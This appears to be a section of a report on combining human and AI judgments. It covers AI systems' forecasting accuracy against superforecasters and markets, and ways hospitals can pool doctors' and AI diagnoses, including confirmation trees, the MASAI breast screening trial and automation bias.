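ForecastBench is better known, but its results are harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, compared AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for their record of unusually accurate forecasts, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Half the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices ("dataset questions"), and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms ("market questions").

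Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Roughly, if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would appear about 41% of the time. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters.

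Cassi's system is itself an aggregate. It breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent material and filters out what is irrelevant or stale. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyzes their reasoning and produces the final probability.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering newer questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set of questions was. For market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, reports that on the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, so they beat the market by 0.017. It reports that Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022, but on other questions in other years. No adjustment can fully settle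 whether a lead of 0.017 in 2024 was harder to get than one of 0.022 in 2026.

The institute lists the age of the human forecasts first among its caveats and describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. Alexander (2026), writing in November after conversations with people at the institute, still cites the July post in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

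Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the people in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and the company cites evidence from a randomized trial that teams do better than individuals.

The objection is reasonable, but the Metaculus results weaken it. The Pros in that tournament did see and discuss one another's forecasts, and they still only slightly outperformed the bots on the same fresh questions. But they had just three days per question, so the tournament doesn't show who would do better at following a question for six months.

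Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports superforecasters' complaint that developers enter new AI systems every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human score by chance. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* argued that the comparison is instead unfair to the AI, because it sets a single model against the median of a crowd. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which pools several models.

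Published scores can also change when the forecasts haven't. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, equal to 100 × (1 − the square root of the adjusted Brier score), on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* put superforecasters at 80.3 on market questions and the best AI at 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6. Dominus shows that the fall came entirely from rescaling, because the pool of questions had become harder for the market. A group that tracks an AI product by its public score should therefore compare scores from the same day.

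### When the good score belongs to the market

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price along with the question, so a system can score respectably by repeating that price. The scores below, from Dominus, show how well this strategy does.

| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
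| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

When the test models weren't shown the market price, they did barely better than someone who always answers 50%. When they were shown it, they looked like competent forecasters, but they would have done better by copying the price.

Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each result would be significant as a single test (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Single tests are probably the fairer way to judge those two, since others had singled them out before Dominus ran the analysis.

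The figure of 442 is a little harsh because it uses the market's price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the question. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 204 (75%) scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

If a group already follows the market, a system that mostly repeats the market price tells it little new, and averaging in that system's forecast largely counts the market twice. Most of a group's own questions also have no market. If a system's leaderboard score came from using market prices, a ministry that wants to know whether a particular port will reopen by March can't expect the system to forecast as well as that score suggests.

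It is hard to prove that a system copies market prices. Good Judgment highlights a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the prices it saw. But half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster will forecast close to the price on those questions. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some of their written explanations mention them.

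A group can get around the problem by withholding the price. In 2025 a team at Bridgewater, an investment firm, did this with its own system, as Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe in *AIA Forecaster*. They blocked the main prediction-market sites and then tested the system with and without the price on 76 of ForecastBench's market questions:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Language model, no search, no price | 0.116 |
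| Language model, no search, with price | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| AIA Forecaster with search, no price | 0.085 |
| AIA Forecaster with search and price | 0.075 |

Without search, the model relied on the market price and still did worse than the price alone. The full system did better than the market without access to the price, so it was finding useful information independently. The size of its lead is uncertain because the test included only 76 questions.

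### What an AI adds to a market price

Markets with more money at stake are harder to beat. Alur and colleagues also collected 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology, and forecast each one on five dates. On these, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111 (lower is better), so a group choosing between them should have followed the market.

But combining the AI's forecasts with the market's did better than either alone. With about a third of the weight on the AI, the score fell to 0.106. The 95% interval for the AI's best weight was 12% to 47%. The true uncertainty may be greater, because the five forecasts on each market share one outcome, which leaves closer to 322 independent cases than 1,610.

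Later results, however, favored using the market alone. *ForecastGym* (2026) averaged four language models' forecasts and blended the result with market prices. The market alone scored 0.176 (lower is better), compared with 0.179 when the models had a fifth of the weight and 0.189 when they had half.

The formula from the worked example explains the difference. The published scores imply that the AI and the market typically disagreed by about 20 percentage points in both studies. In the Bridgewater study, D was about 0.043 and the AI trailed the market by only 0.015, so it could still add useful information to the market's forecast. In *ForecastGym*, D was about 0.034 and the models trailed by 0.043, so too much of their disagreement with the market was error for them to help.

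The kind of market also matters. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that, in markets on whether a company will use a particular word in its earnings call, combining the market price with a language model's forecast improved on the market price alone. A model that can read a company's earlier calls seems well suited to predicting its wording. The researchers warn that the result may not hold for other kinds of contract.

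Any of these comparisons can mislead if the two sides forecast at different times. A market's closing price reflects news up to the last minute, which a model may not have. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore compared language models with the market price on the date each model's training data ended. Even then, the models' Brier scores were 1.61 to 2.64 times the market's. Averaging the models didn't help much, since their mean still scored about twice as badly as the market.

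Testing an AI on questions that have already resolved can also make it look more accurate than it is. Researchers often do this because they can score thousands of forecasts in a day, but a search for "Google stock price analysis" may turn up an article that reveals the answer, even if the search is limited to articles from before the forecast date. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information. When they set each forecast to 50% on the questions with the most suspicious results, as if the system had no information, its overall score barely changed, from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

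They also ran the system on markets that had not yet closed, so the outcomes could not leak. On the 64 that resolved within days, it scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, but 64 cases are too few to tell the two apart. A group evaluating a product should ask for results on questions that were still open when the system made its forecasts, or collect its own, even if that means far fewer cases.

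### Whether the AI should do the combining

A system that pools several forecasts should at least beat their plain mean. Alur and colleagues tried several methods on about 500 ForecastBench questions, each time starting from ten separate forecasts by their own system. A single forecast scored 0.118 and the mean of ten scored 0.114, where lower is better. When they asked a language model to read all ten and give a final forecast, it scored 0.117, worse than the mean. The transcripts showed that the model gave too much attention to outliers.

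The model did better when it was instead instructed to find points on which the ten forecasts disagreed, run new searches to settle them, and replace the mean only when it was highly confident in the change. This brought the score to 0.1125, a small improvement over the mean that seems to have come from checking facts rather than weighing opinions.

A larger gain came from correcting language models' tendency to hedge, such as giving 60% where 85% would be right. The researchers multiplied the log-odds of each final forecast by √3, which moves 70% to 81% and 30% to 19%. The score improved to 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median, a difference too small to be statistically significant. When they applied the same kind of correction to the superforecasters, using the multiplier that gave them the best score, the AI's score remained slightly better. A group that corrects the AI's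 forecasts should also correct its own before comparing the two, or it will mistake the benefit of the correction for a benefit of the AI.

Discussion between models may also help if the models differ. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), deliberation improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model.

### People and AI forecasting together

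The methods discussed so far combine forecasts with a fixed rule. Many analysts will instead work with a chatbot, and there is less evidence on how well this works. The same survey describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having to think the question through in conversation, though the study was not designed to test this.

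Human forecasts can also help models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarizes a 2024 experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which showing language models the median human forecast made their predictions 17% to 28% more accurate. Those models are now old, and the result has the same weakness as a good score on ForecastBench, since a model can improve just by moving toward the crowd. The paper also describes a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts of groups of 2 to 16 members. Mixed groups did better than all-human or all-model ones, because the models were individually more accurate and the people's answers varied more.

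*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) reports a small trial from July 2026 in which 78 people in Berkeley, California, worked in teams of three. Twelve teams had no AI, and fourteen had access to one of four language models. What the people brought to the task, rather than their model's benchmark scores, predicted how well the teams with AI did.

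The author also sorted the people with AI into those who adopted its answer, those who used it to check their own guess, and those who reasoned back and forth with it. People chose their own styles, and the choice was correlated with their abilities, so we can't conclude from the trial that changing someone's style, such as by training them in the third, would improve their forecasts. Fourteen teams are also too few to establish that the choice of model doesn't matter.

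To test whether the AI helps, a team needs to know what its analysts would have forecast without it, and the team can't find that out once they have read the AI's answer. Writing down a probability before opening the chatbot takes a few seconds and lets the team check later whether the conversation improved the forecast.

### Questions unlike the ones in the test

Tournament questions usually ask whether something will happen by a date. Public bodies more often need to know what will happen if they do something, such as whether crime will rise if they cut police funding. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions like this one, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected it to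 improve gradually.

Even a good conditional forecast may not show what effect a policy would have. Suppose an AI correctly forecasts that crime will be higher if the city cuts police funding. This might be because cities cut funding when their budgets are in trouble, and the same trouble would raise crime even without the cut. The forecast would get a good Brier score, but a council would be wrong to read it as an estimate of the cut's effect.

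A council can include conditional questions in its own test and score the ones whose condition comes true. It will need to write more than it expects to score, because every "if we cut funding" question goes unscored when the council decides not to cut it.

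## Choosing how to combine human and AI judgments in medical diagnosis

A hospital can't average "melanoma" and "harmless mole" the way a forecasting team averages two probabilities. If it wants to use both a doctor's judgment and an AI's, it has to decide which judgment comes first, whether either is informed by the other, and what to do when they differ.

Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless and an AI system classifies the photograph as melanoma. The hospital could handle this in four ways:

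- With the AI as adviser, the dermatologist forms her view, sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision.
- With weighted pooling, several doctors and one or more models diagnose the mole separately. A formula adds up their answers and gives more weight to those with better records.
- With a hybrid confirmation tree, the dermatologist and the AI answer separately. If they had agreed, their answer would stand. Because they disagree, a second dermatologist decides.
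- With an AI-written synthesis, the dermatologist and the AI each assess the mole, the AI writes a comparison of the two assessments, and the dermatologist decides after reading it.

The first and last methods leave the decision with the doctor who made the original judgment. Pooling and the tree can both overrule her, so a hospital that adopts either has to decide beforehand whether she may object.

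### Pooling ranked lists of diagnoses

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested weighted pooling on 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practice diagnosing written cases. Doctors had already submitted 40,762 responses, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same case descriptions to five language models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large) and asked each to rank its five most probable diagnoses.

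Before a program can count diagnoses as votes, it has to match those that mean the same thing, such as "HIV disease" and "HIV infection". The researchers' software first standardized spelling, plurals and acronyms. It then looked for an exact match among the entries and synonyms of SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that includes more than 83,000 disorders. It found one for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, the software turned each phrase into a list of numbers representing its meaning and chose the closest entry. When the researchers tested this second method on the phrases that had an exact match, it chose the same entry 99.4% of the time. Those phrases were easier to match, though, so the method probably makes more mistakes on phrases without an exact match.

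To combine the lists, the formula gives a diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. It multiplies these points by the judge's weight and adds them up. Here is an invented case in which two doctors have a weight of 1 and a model has a weight of 1.2:

| Diagnosis | Doctor A | Doctor B | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcoidosis | 1st: 1.0 | 2nd: 0.5 | 3rd: 0.4 | 1.9 |
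| Tuberculosis | 2nd: 0.5 | not listed | 1st: 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Lymphoma | not listed | 1st: 1.0 | 2nd: 0.6 | 1.6 |

If only first choices counted, the model's tuberculosis would win. Sarcoidosis wins because all three judges considered it plausible.

The researchers learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. A judge's weight rose with each correct diagnosis, and rose more when the other judges had missed that diagnosis. Many physicians had diagnosed only a few cases, so the researchers gave all physicians the same weight. Learned weights usually worked better than equal weights, but pools with equal weights generally outperformed individual physicians and models. A hospital without past records could therefore start with equal weights.

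Four of the five models outperformed the average physician, and the pool of all five outperformed 85% of physicians. Yet adding a single physician's list of diagnoses improved every model and the pool of all five. Groups of physicians gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another physician.

The physicians helped because they made different mistakes from the models. The models' lists lacked the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, most often in first place, and groups of five physicians had listed it in 55% to 65%.

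Open-ended questions also make shared mistakes less damaging. Two judges who are both wrong on a yes-or-no question must give the same answer, but when there are thousands of possible diseases, they will often name different wrong ones, so the correct diagnosis tends to collect the most points. This is how one doctor and one model could beat the better of the two here, which they can't do if they share only yes-or-no verdicts. The models' wrong answers matched one another more often than they matched the physicians', so a second model is less useful than you would expect from its accuracy alone.

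The gain in a real clinic would probably be smaller. The platform's editors choose cases partly for their teaching value, which may exclude routine cases and very hard ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement they found as an upper bound. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and even among these, the best model gained least from adding physicians.

### Asking a second doctor only when the first disagrees with the AI

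The hybrid confirmation tree needs no weights or past records, which makes it easier to introduce than weighted pooling. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the adviser arrangement in ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions. Four datasets were medical, two on skin cancer and two on colonoscopy. The others covered tasks such as spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested.

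The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled difference was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

The two arrangements differ only when the person and the AI disagree. When the AI was right and the person was wrong, people who saw its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while a tie-breaker who had judged the case independently sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, people rejected its advice 80% of the time, but tie-breakers, who were often misled by the same cases as the AI, sided against it only 47% of the time.

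The tree came out ahead because the AI was right more often than not when it disagreed with someone. In an average 100 cases, the numbers work out as follows:

| Disagreement | Cases | Correct with AI as adviser | Correct with a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| AI wrong, person right | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Total | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

(These rates come from a separate statistical model, so the difference of 3.5 doesn't exactly match the pooled 4.45.)

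Following the AI in all 34 disagreements would also have produced 21 correct answers. On these averages, the tree did better than people taking advice but only about as well as the AI alone. Whether it beats the AI depends on the task and on who breaks ties.

Berger and colleagues simulated the tree from existing data. For each case, they took people who had answered without AI help and paired them in every possible way, treating one as the first judge and the other as the tie-breaker. The people treated as tie-breakers didn't know they were breaking a tie. A real second doctor would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, which might make her more careful or lead her to guess which answer came from the AI and defer to it. A hospital could hide both answers from her, but only a trial would show how well the tree works with real tie-breakers.

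The choice of tie-breaker made a large difference. The researchers sorted people into three groups by their unaided accuracy. When a person from the weakest group had a tie-breaker from the strongest, the tree was 17 points more accurate than that person with AI advice, but when both came from the weakest group, it was 1 point less accurate. Senior doctors should therefore break the ties. They would see only the disputed cases, which made up 22% to 49% of the total, depending on the dataset.

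The tree usually outperformed AI advice even when the advice came with explanations. It did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two, and worse in three. All three losses were on a hotel-review task in which unaided people scored 51%, barely better than chance, so a human tie-breaker was little help.

### Working out what each arrangement should score

A hospital can estimate these results for its own doctors. Let h be the accuracy of each doctor and a the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that all their errors are independent. The tree reaches the right answer if the first doctor and the AI are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the tie-breaker is too:

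Tree = ha + h(1−a)h + (1−h)ah

For h = 0.75 and a = 0.85, this is 0.638 + 0.084 + 0.159 = 0.881.

With the AI as adviser, the outcome depends on what the doctor does when the AI disagrees with her. If she rejects 80% of wrong advice and adopts 34% of correct advice, as in the ten datasets, then:

Adviser = ha + h(1−a) × 0.80 + (1−h)a × 0.34

This gives 0.638 + 0.090 + 0.072 = 0.800. The next table adds the other options and repeats the calculation for a better AI.

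| Arrangement | AI is 85% accurate | AI is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| One doctor with AI as adviser | 80.0% | 82.3% |
| Majority of three doctors | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| AI alone | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 88.1% | 91.9% |
| *Share of cases needing a tie-breaker* | 32.5% | 27.5% |

With the 85% AI, the tree is the most accurate option, and it uses an average of 1.33 doctors per case. A three-doctor majority would need 2.38, even if the third doctor reads only the cases on which the first two disagree. In an earlier paper on six datasets, Berger and colleagues found that the tree needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a majority vote.

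With the 95% accurate AI, the tree does worse than the AI alone because the tie-breaker overturns more correct AI answers than wrong ones. This AI is right in 86% of its disagreements with the first doctor, while the tie-breaker is right only 75% of the time. An 85% accurate AI is right in only 65% of its disagreements, so the same tie-breaker improves on it. The tree stops outperforming the AI alone when the AI's accuracy reaches 90%, the same threshold at which an AI should overrule two agreeing doctors.

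Instead of using this tree as it is or removing doctors altogether, the hospital could find a tie-breaker who is right more than 86% of the time on disputed cases, or require three doctors to agree before they overrule the AI. Under the three-doctor rule, if the first doctor disagrees with the AI, a second reads the case, and if she disagrees too, a third does. The AI's answer stands as soon as one of them agrees with it. With doctors who are 75% accurate, this rule is right 95.6% of the time and uses an average of 1.36 doctors per case. That is only 0.6 percentage points better than the AI alone, and the gain would shrink if the doctors tended to make the same mistakes.

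If a hospital lowers the AI's threshold to miss fewer melanomas, the tree will send a second doctor more of the moles that the first doctor considers harmless.

These calculations apply to doctors who have not seen the AI's answer. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, suggests that pooling judgments can also help when all the doctors have seen the same AI advice. Participants without AI help were right 67.8% of the time, and simulated committees of them were right 70.5% of the time. The committees would have reached 75.6% if their members' errors had been independent. Participants who had AI help during the task were more accurate, their remaining errors were less alike, and they gained more from a vote. A hospital that already uses an AI adviser could therefore still benefit from a second doctor's opinion, although the evidence for this comes from one experiment.

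### Whether doctors still improve on newer models

The pooling study would be more useful if someone repeated it with current models, but no one seems to have done so. The newer evidence is less direct, and most of it suggests that doctors now add less to a combined diagnosis.

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of answers to health questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, newer models were outscoring physicians without such edits. HealthBench also scores qualities such as communication and completeness, so a busy doctor's short answer may lose points even when the diagnosis is right.

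In primary care, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared a system called Doctorina with eight physicians, who each answered about 30 cases. The system's first diagnosis matched the reference answer more often than any of the physicians' did, by 7 to 47 percentage points. Pooling could still help, because a physician who is less accurate overall can catch some of an AI's mistakes. But when the gap is large, a single physician who disagrees with the AI is usually the one who is wrong.

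In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians, nearly all fully trained, answered multiple-choice dermatology questions, saw an AI assistant's answer and sources, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right on 87.5% of the same 736 decisions, so the physicians would have done better by copying it every time.

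On 219 decisions, either the physician or the AI was right, but not both, and the AI was right on 171 of them (78%). A tie-breaker choosing between their answers would have had to be right in more than 78% of these cases to improve on following the AI. The physicians' unaided accuracy was well below that, although choosing between two answers is easier than choosing from the full list. The assistant ran on Llama 4 Scout, which is far from the strongest model available. With GPT-5, the same assistant scored 93% on a larger set of questions.

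These physicians were more willing to take advice than people in the ten datasets. They adopted correct advice 64% of the time, compared with 34% in the datasets, but rejected wrong advice only 65% of the time, compared with 80%. At those rates, and with an 85% accurate AI, the adviser arrangement in the table above would be right about 85% of the time instead of 80%. That is as accurate as the AI alone but still less accurate than the tree.

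Doctors may still have more to contribute on some tasks. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases and found that all were weakest at differential diagnosis, which means listing the diseases that could explain the symptoms. They were better at naming the final diagnosis and managing the patient's care. A hospital might therefore ask doctors to propose possible diseases before they see the model's list. Written cases also leave out examining the patient and deciding what to ask, so they can't show how much doctors contribute by gathering information.

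A hospital can find out whether its doctors improve on its AI by recording the original answers of both for every case that a biopsy or later test settles, then looking only at the cases where they disagreed. If a second doctor would have been right in 75 of 100 disagreements, having that doctor break the tie is worth paying for when the AI was right in 60, but does harm when the AI was right in 90.

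### Letting the AI write a synthesis

A doctor who learns only that the AI disagrees has little basis for deciding which of them is right. A written synthesis is supposed to help by setting out the evidence on each side. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases.

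In one group, the AI gave a second opinion. The physicians first answered using references such as Google or PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. It produced its own analysis, followed by a table showing who had proposed each diagnosis and the evidence for and against it. The physicians could question the AI and revise their answers. The other group saw the AI's analysis as a first opinion, before answering, and could ask for the table afterward.

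Graders who didn't know where the answers came from scored them on the diagnoses considered, the evidence cited, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.)

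Both groups did better with the AI than physicians did with ordinary references. But the 75% figure for ordinary references comes from the second-opinion group's initial answers, so some of that group's improvement may come from looking at each case twice. The trial had no group that took a second look without AI.

Neither group scored higher than the AI alone, though the differences were not statistically significant. The AI's score is based on only 30 responses to six cases, so the trial is not enough to tell whether the physicians added anything.

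Showing the AI's analysis first made no clear difference to the overall score. The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). This is some reason to show the AI's analysis first, but it comes from one part of the score in a small trial.

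The order also affected the AI. When it saw the physician's three diagnoses first, it was instructed to disregard them and analyze the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, all three still appeared in its analysis 48% of the time, compared with only 3% when it had not seen them.

A hospital can prevent such false confirmation by running the AI on the case file alone and withholding its answer until the physician has recorded hers. This would keep the two judgments independent. The hospital could then compare them in a separate step, and could also use them in a confirmation tree. The trial didn't test this design.

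Some physicians did worse after consulting the AI. In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The system also failed to show the synthesis in about 10% of that group's cases.

It is unclear how much the synthesis itself helped. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in an earlier trial with the same cases, physicians using ordinary GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Everett and colleagues attribute the better result in their trial to its collaborative design. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one, so experience could explain part of the difference. Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning physicians to see the AI's answer with or without the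 synthesis.

### What breast screening shows in practice

Most of the evidence so far comes from written cases and simulations. Breast screening is the best-tested use in practice, because researchers have randomly assigned tens of thousands of women to different ways of reading their mammograms and followed them to see which cancers the readers missed.

The largest completed trial is MASAI, in Sweden. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, and the radiologists could see the AI's findings. MASAI therefore combined the adviser arrangement with a rule for when to add a second radiologist. The AI never decided alone whether to recall a woman for more tests.

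Sánchez reviews the trial's three published analyses. The main results, from about 106,000 women, were:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

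The AI group found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and without raising more false alarms. For a screening program that is short of radiologists, this is strong evidence in favor of the arrangement.

It is less certain whether the extra detection improves women's health. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the number that appeared between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or never. Finding a cancer earlier can save a life, but finding one that would never have caused harm is overdiagnosis and can lead to unnecessary treatment.

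An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Those features make a benefit plausible, but none of MASAI's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial also doesn't show whether MASAI's arrangement is the best one, because it compared AI-supported reading only with reading by two radiologists, not with the AI alone or a confirmation tree. An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to independent aggregation. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The radiologists and AI together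 did better than the two radiologists alone, but this approach required more work from radiologists than MASAI's because two of them still read every mammogram.

Results for one version of the software may not hold for the next. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the version that MASAI used and a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would send about half as many of these cancers to a single reader. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of the cancers that had appeared between screenings, so more than half of these cancers, which radiologists had missed, would still have gone to only one reader.

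England is now testing a more direct replacement, with software taking the place of the second human reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). The trial began in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, 2026, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*). If the screening centers send disagreements between the radiologist and the AI to another radiologist, this will be close to a full-scale test of the confirmation tree.

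AI can also help to decide who needs another test. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI identified women who were at high risk of breast cancer although their mammograms looked normal. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. The AI had selected the women in both groups, so the result shows that MRI helps such women, but not that the AI selects them better than another method would. It does suggest a cautious response when an AI disagrees with a radiologist's all-clear. The hospital can order a scan, which will often show which assessment was right, without first deciding which to believe.

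## How people respond to AI advice that is right and advice that is wrong

A doctor with an AI adviser has to assess the advice as well as the patient. She can adopt the AI's mistakes (automation bias) or reject answers that would have corrected her own (under-reliance).

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, divide the effects of automation bias into commission errors, in which a person adopts the system's wrong answer, and omission errors, in which a person misses something because the system didn't flag it. A radiologist makes a commission error if she calls a harmless shadow a tumor because the software marked it, and an omission error if she passes over a real tumor because the software didn't mark it.

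Under-reliance is also common. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice, even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

The obvious remedies for accepting wrong advice and for rejecting correct advice each make the other error more likely. If a hospital shows its doctors the AI's worst mistakes, they will probably reject more of its advice, including advice that is correct. Showing them the AI's excellent record will probably lead them to accept more, including advice that is wrong. To reduce both errors at once, the doctors have to get better at telling good advice from bad.

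### Reliance as a detection problem

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell right advice from wrong from how readily they accept advice at all. Berger and colleagues apply it to cases in which a person and the AI disagree. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct advice that the person adopts. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice that she adopts. Two formulas turn these rates into measures of discrimination (d′) and response bias (c):

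d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means she adopts right and wrong advice equally often. A positive c means she leans toward rejecting advice, and a negative c toward accepting it.

Across Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people adopted 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice. They could barely tell the two apart (d′ = 0.43) and were reluctant to change their minds (c = 0.63). The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice (d′ = 0.74) and had almost no bias toward accepting or rejecting it.

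The next table shows what would happen if people in the ten datasets changed one of these traits. It uses the datasets' averages of 34 disagreements per 100 cases, with the AI right in 21 of those 34.

| | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Correct answers in 34 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 34% | 20% | 17.5 |
| Same discrimination, no leaning | 58% | 42% | 19.9 |
| Same discrimination, ideal leaning | 91% | 82% | 21.5 |
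| Accepting all advice | 100% | 100% | 21.0 |
| Twice the discrimination, no leaning | 67% | 33% | 22.6 |

If people were no longer reluctant to follow AI advice, they would give more correct answers but also adopt twice as much wrong advice. They are so poor at telling right advice from wrong that even someone who followed the AI exactly as readily as they should would do hardly better than someone who copied it every time. Doubling people's ability to tell right advice from wrong would help more than any change in how readily they follow the AI.

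The tie-breakers in the hybrid confirmation tree had a d′ of 0.48, so they were hardly better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones than people who saw its advice. The tree gained mainly because it accepted the AI's answer more often. (These are averages over very different tasks, so individual datasets may differ.)

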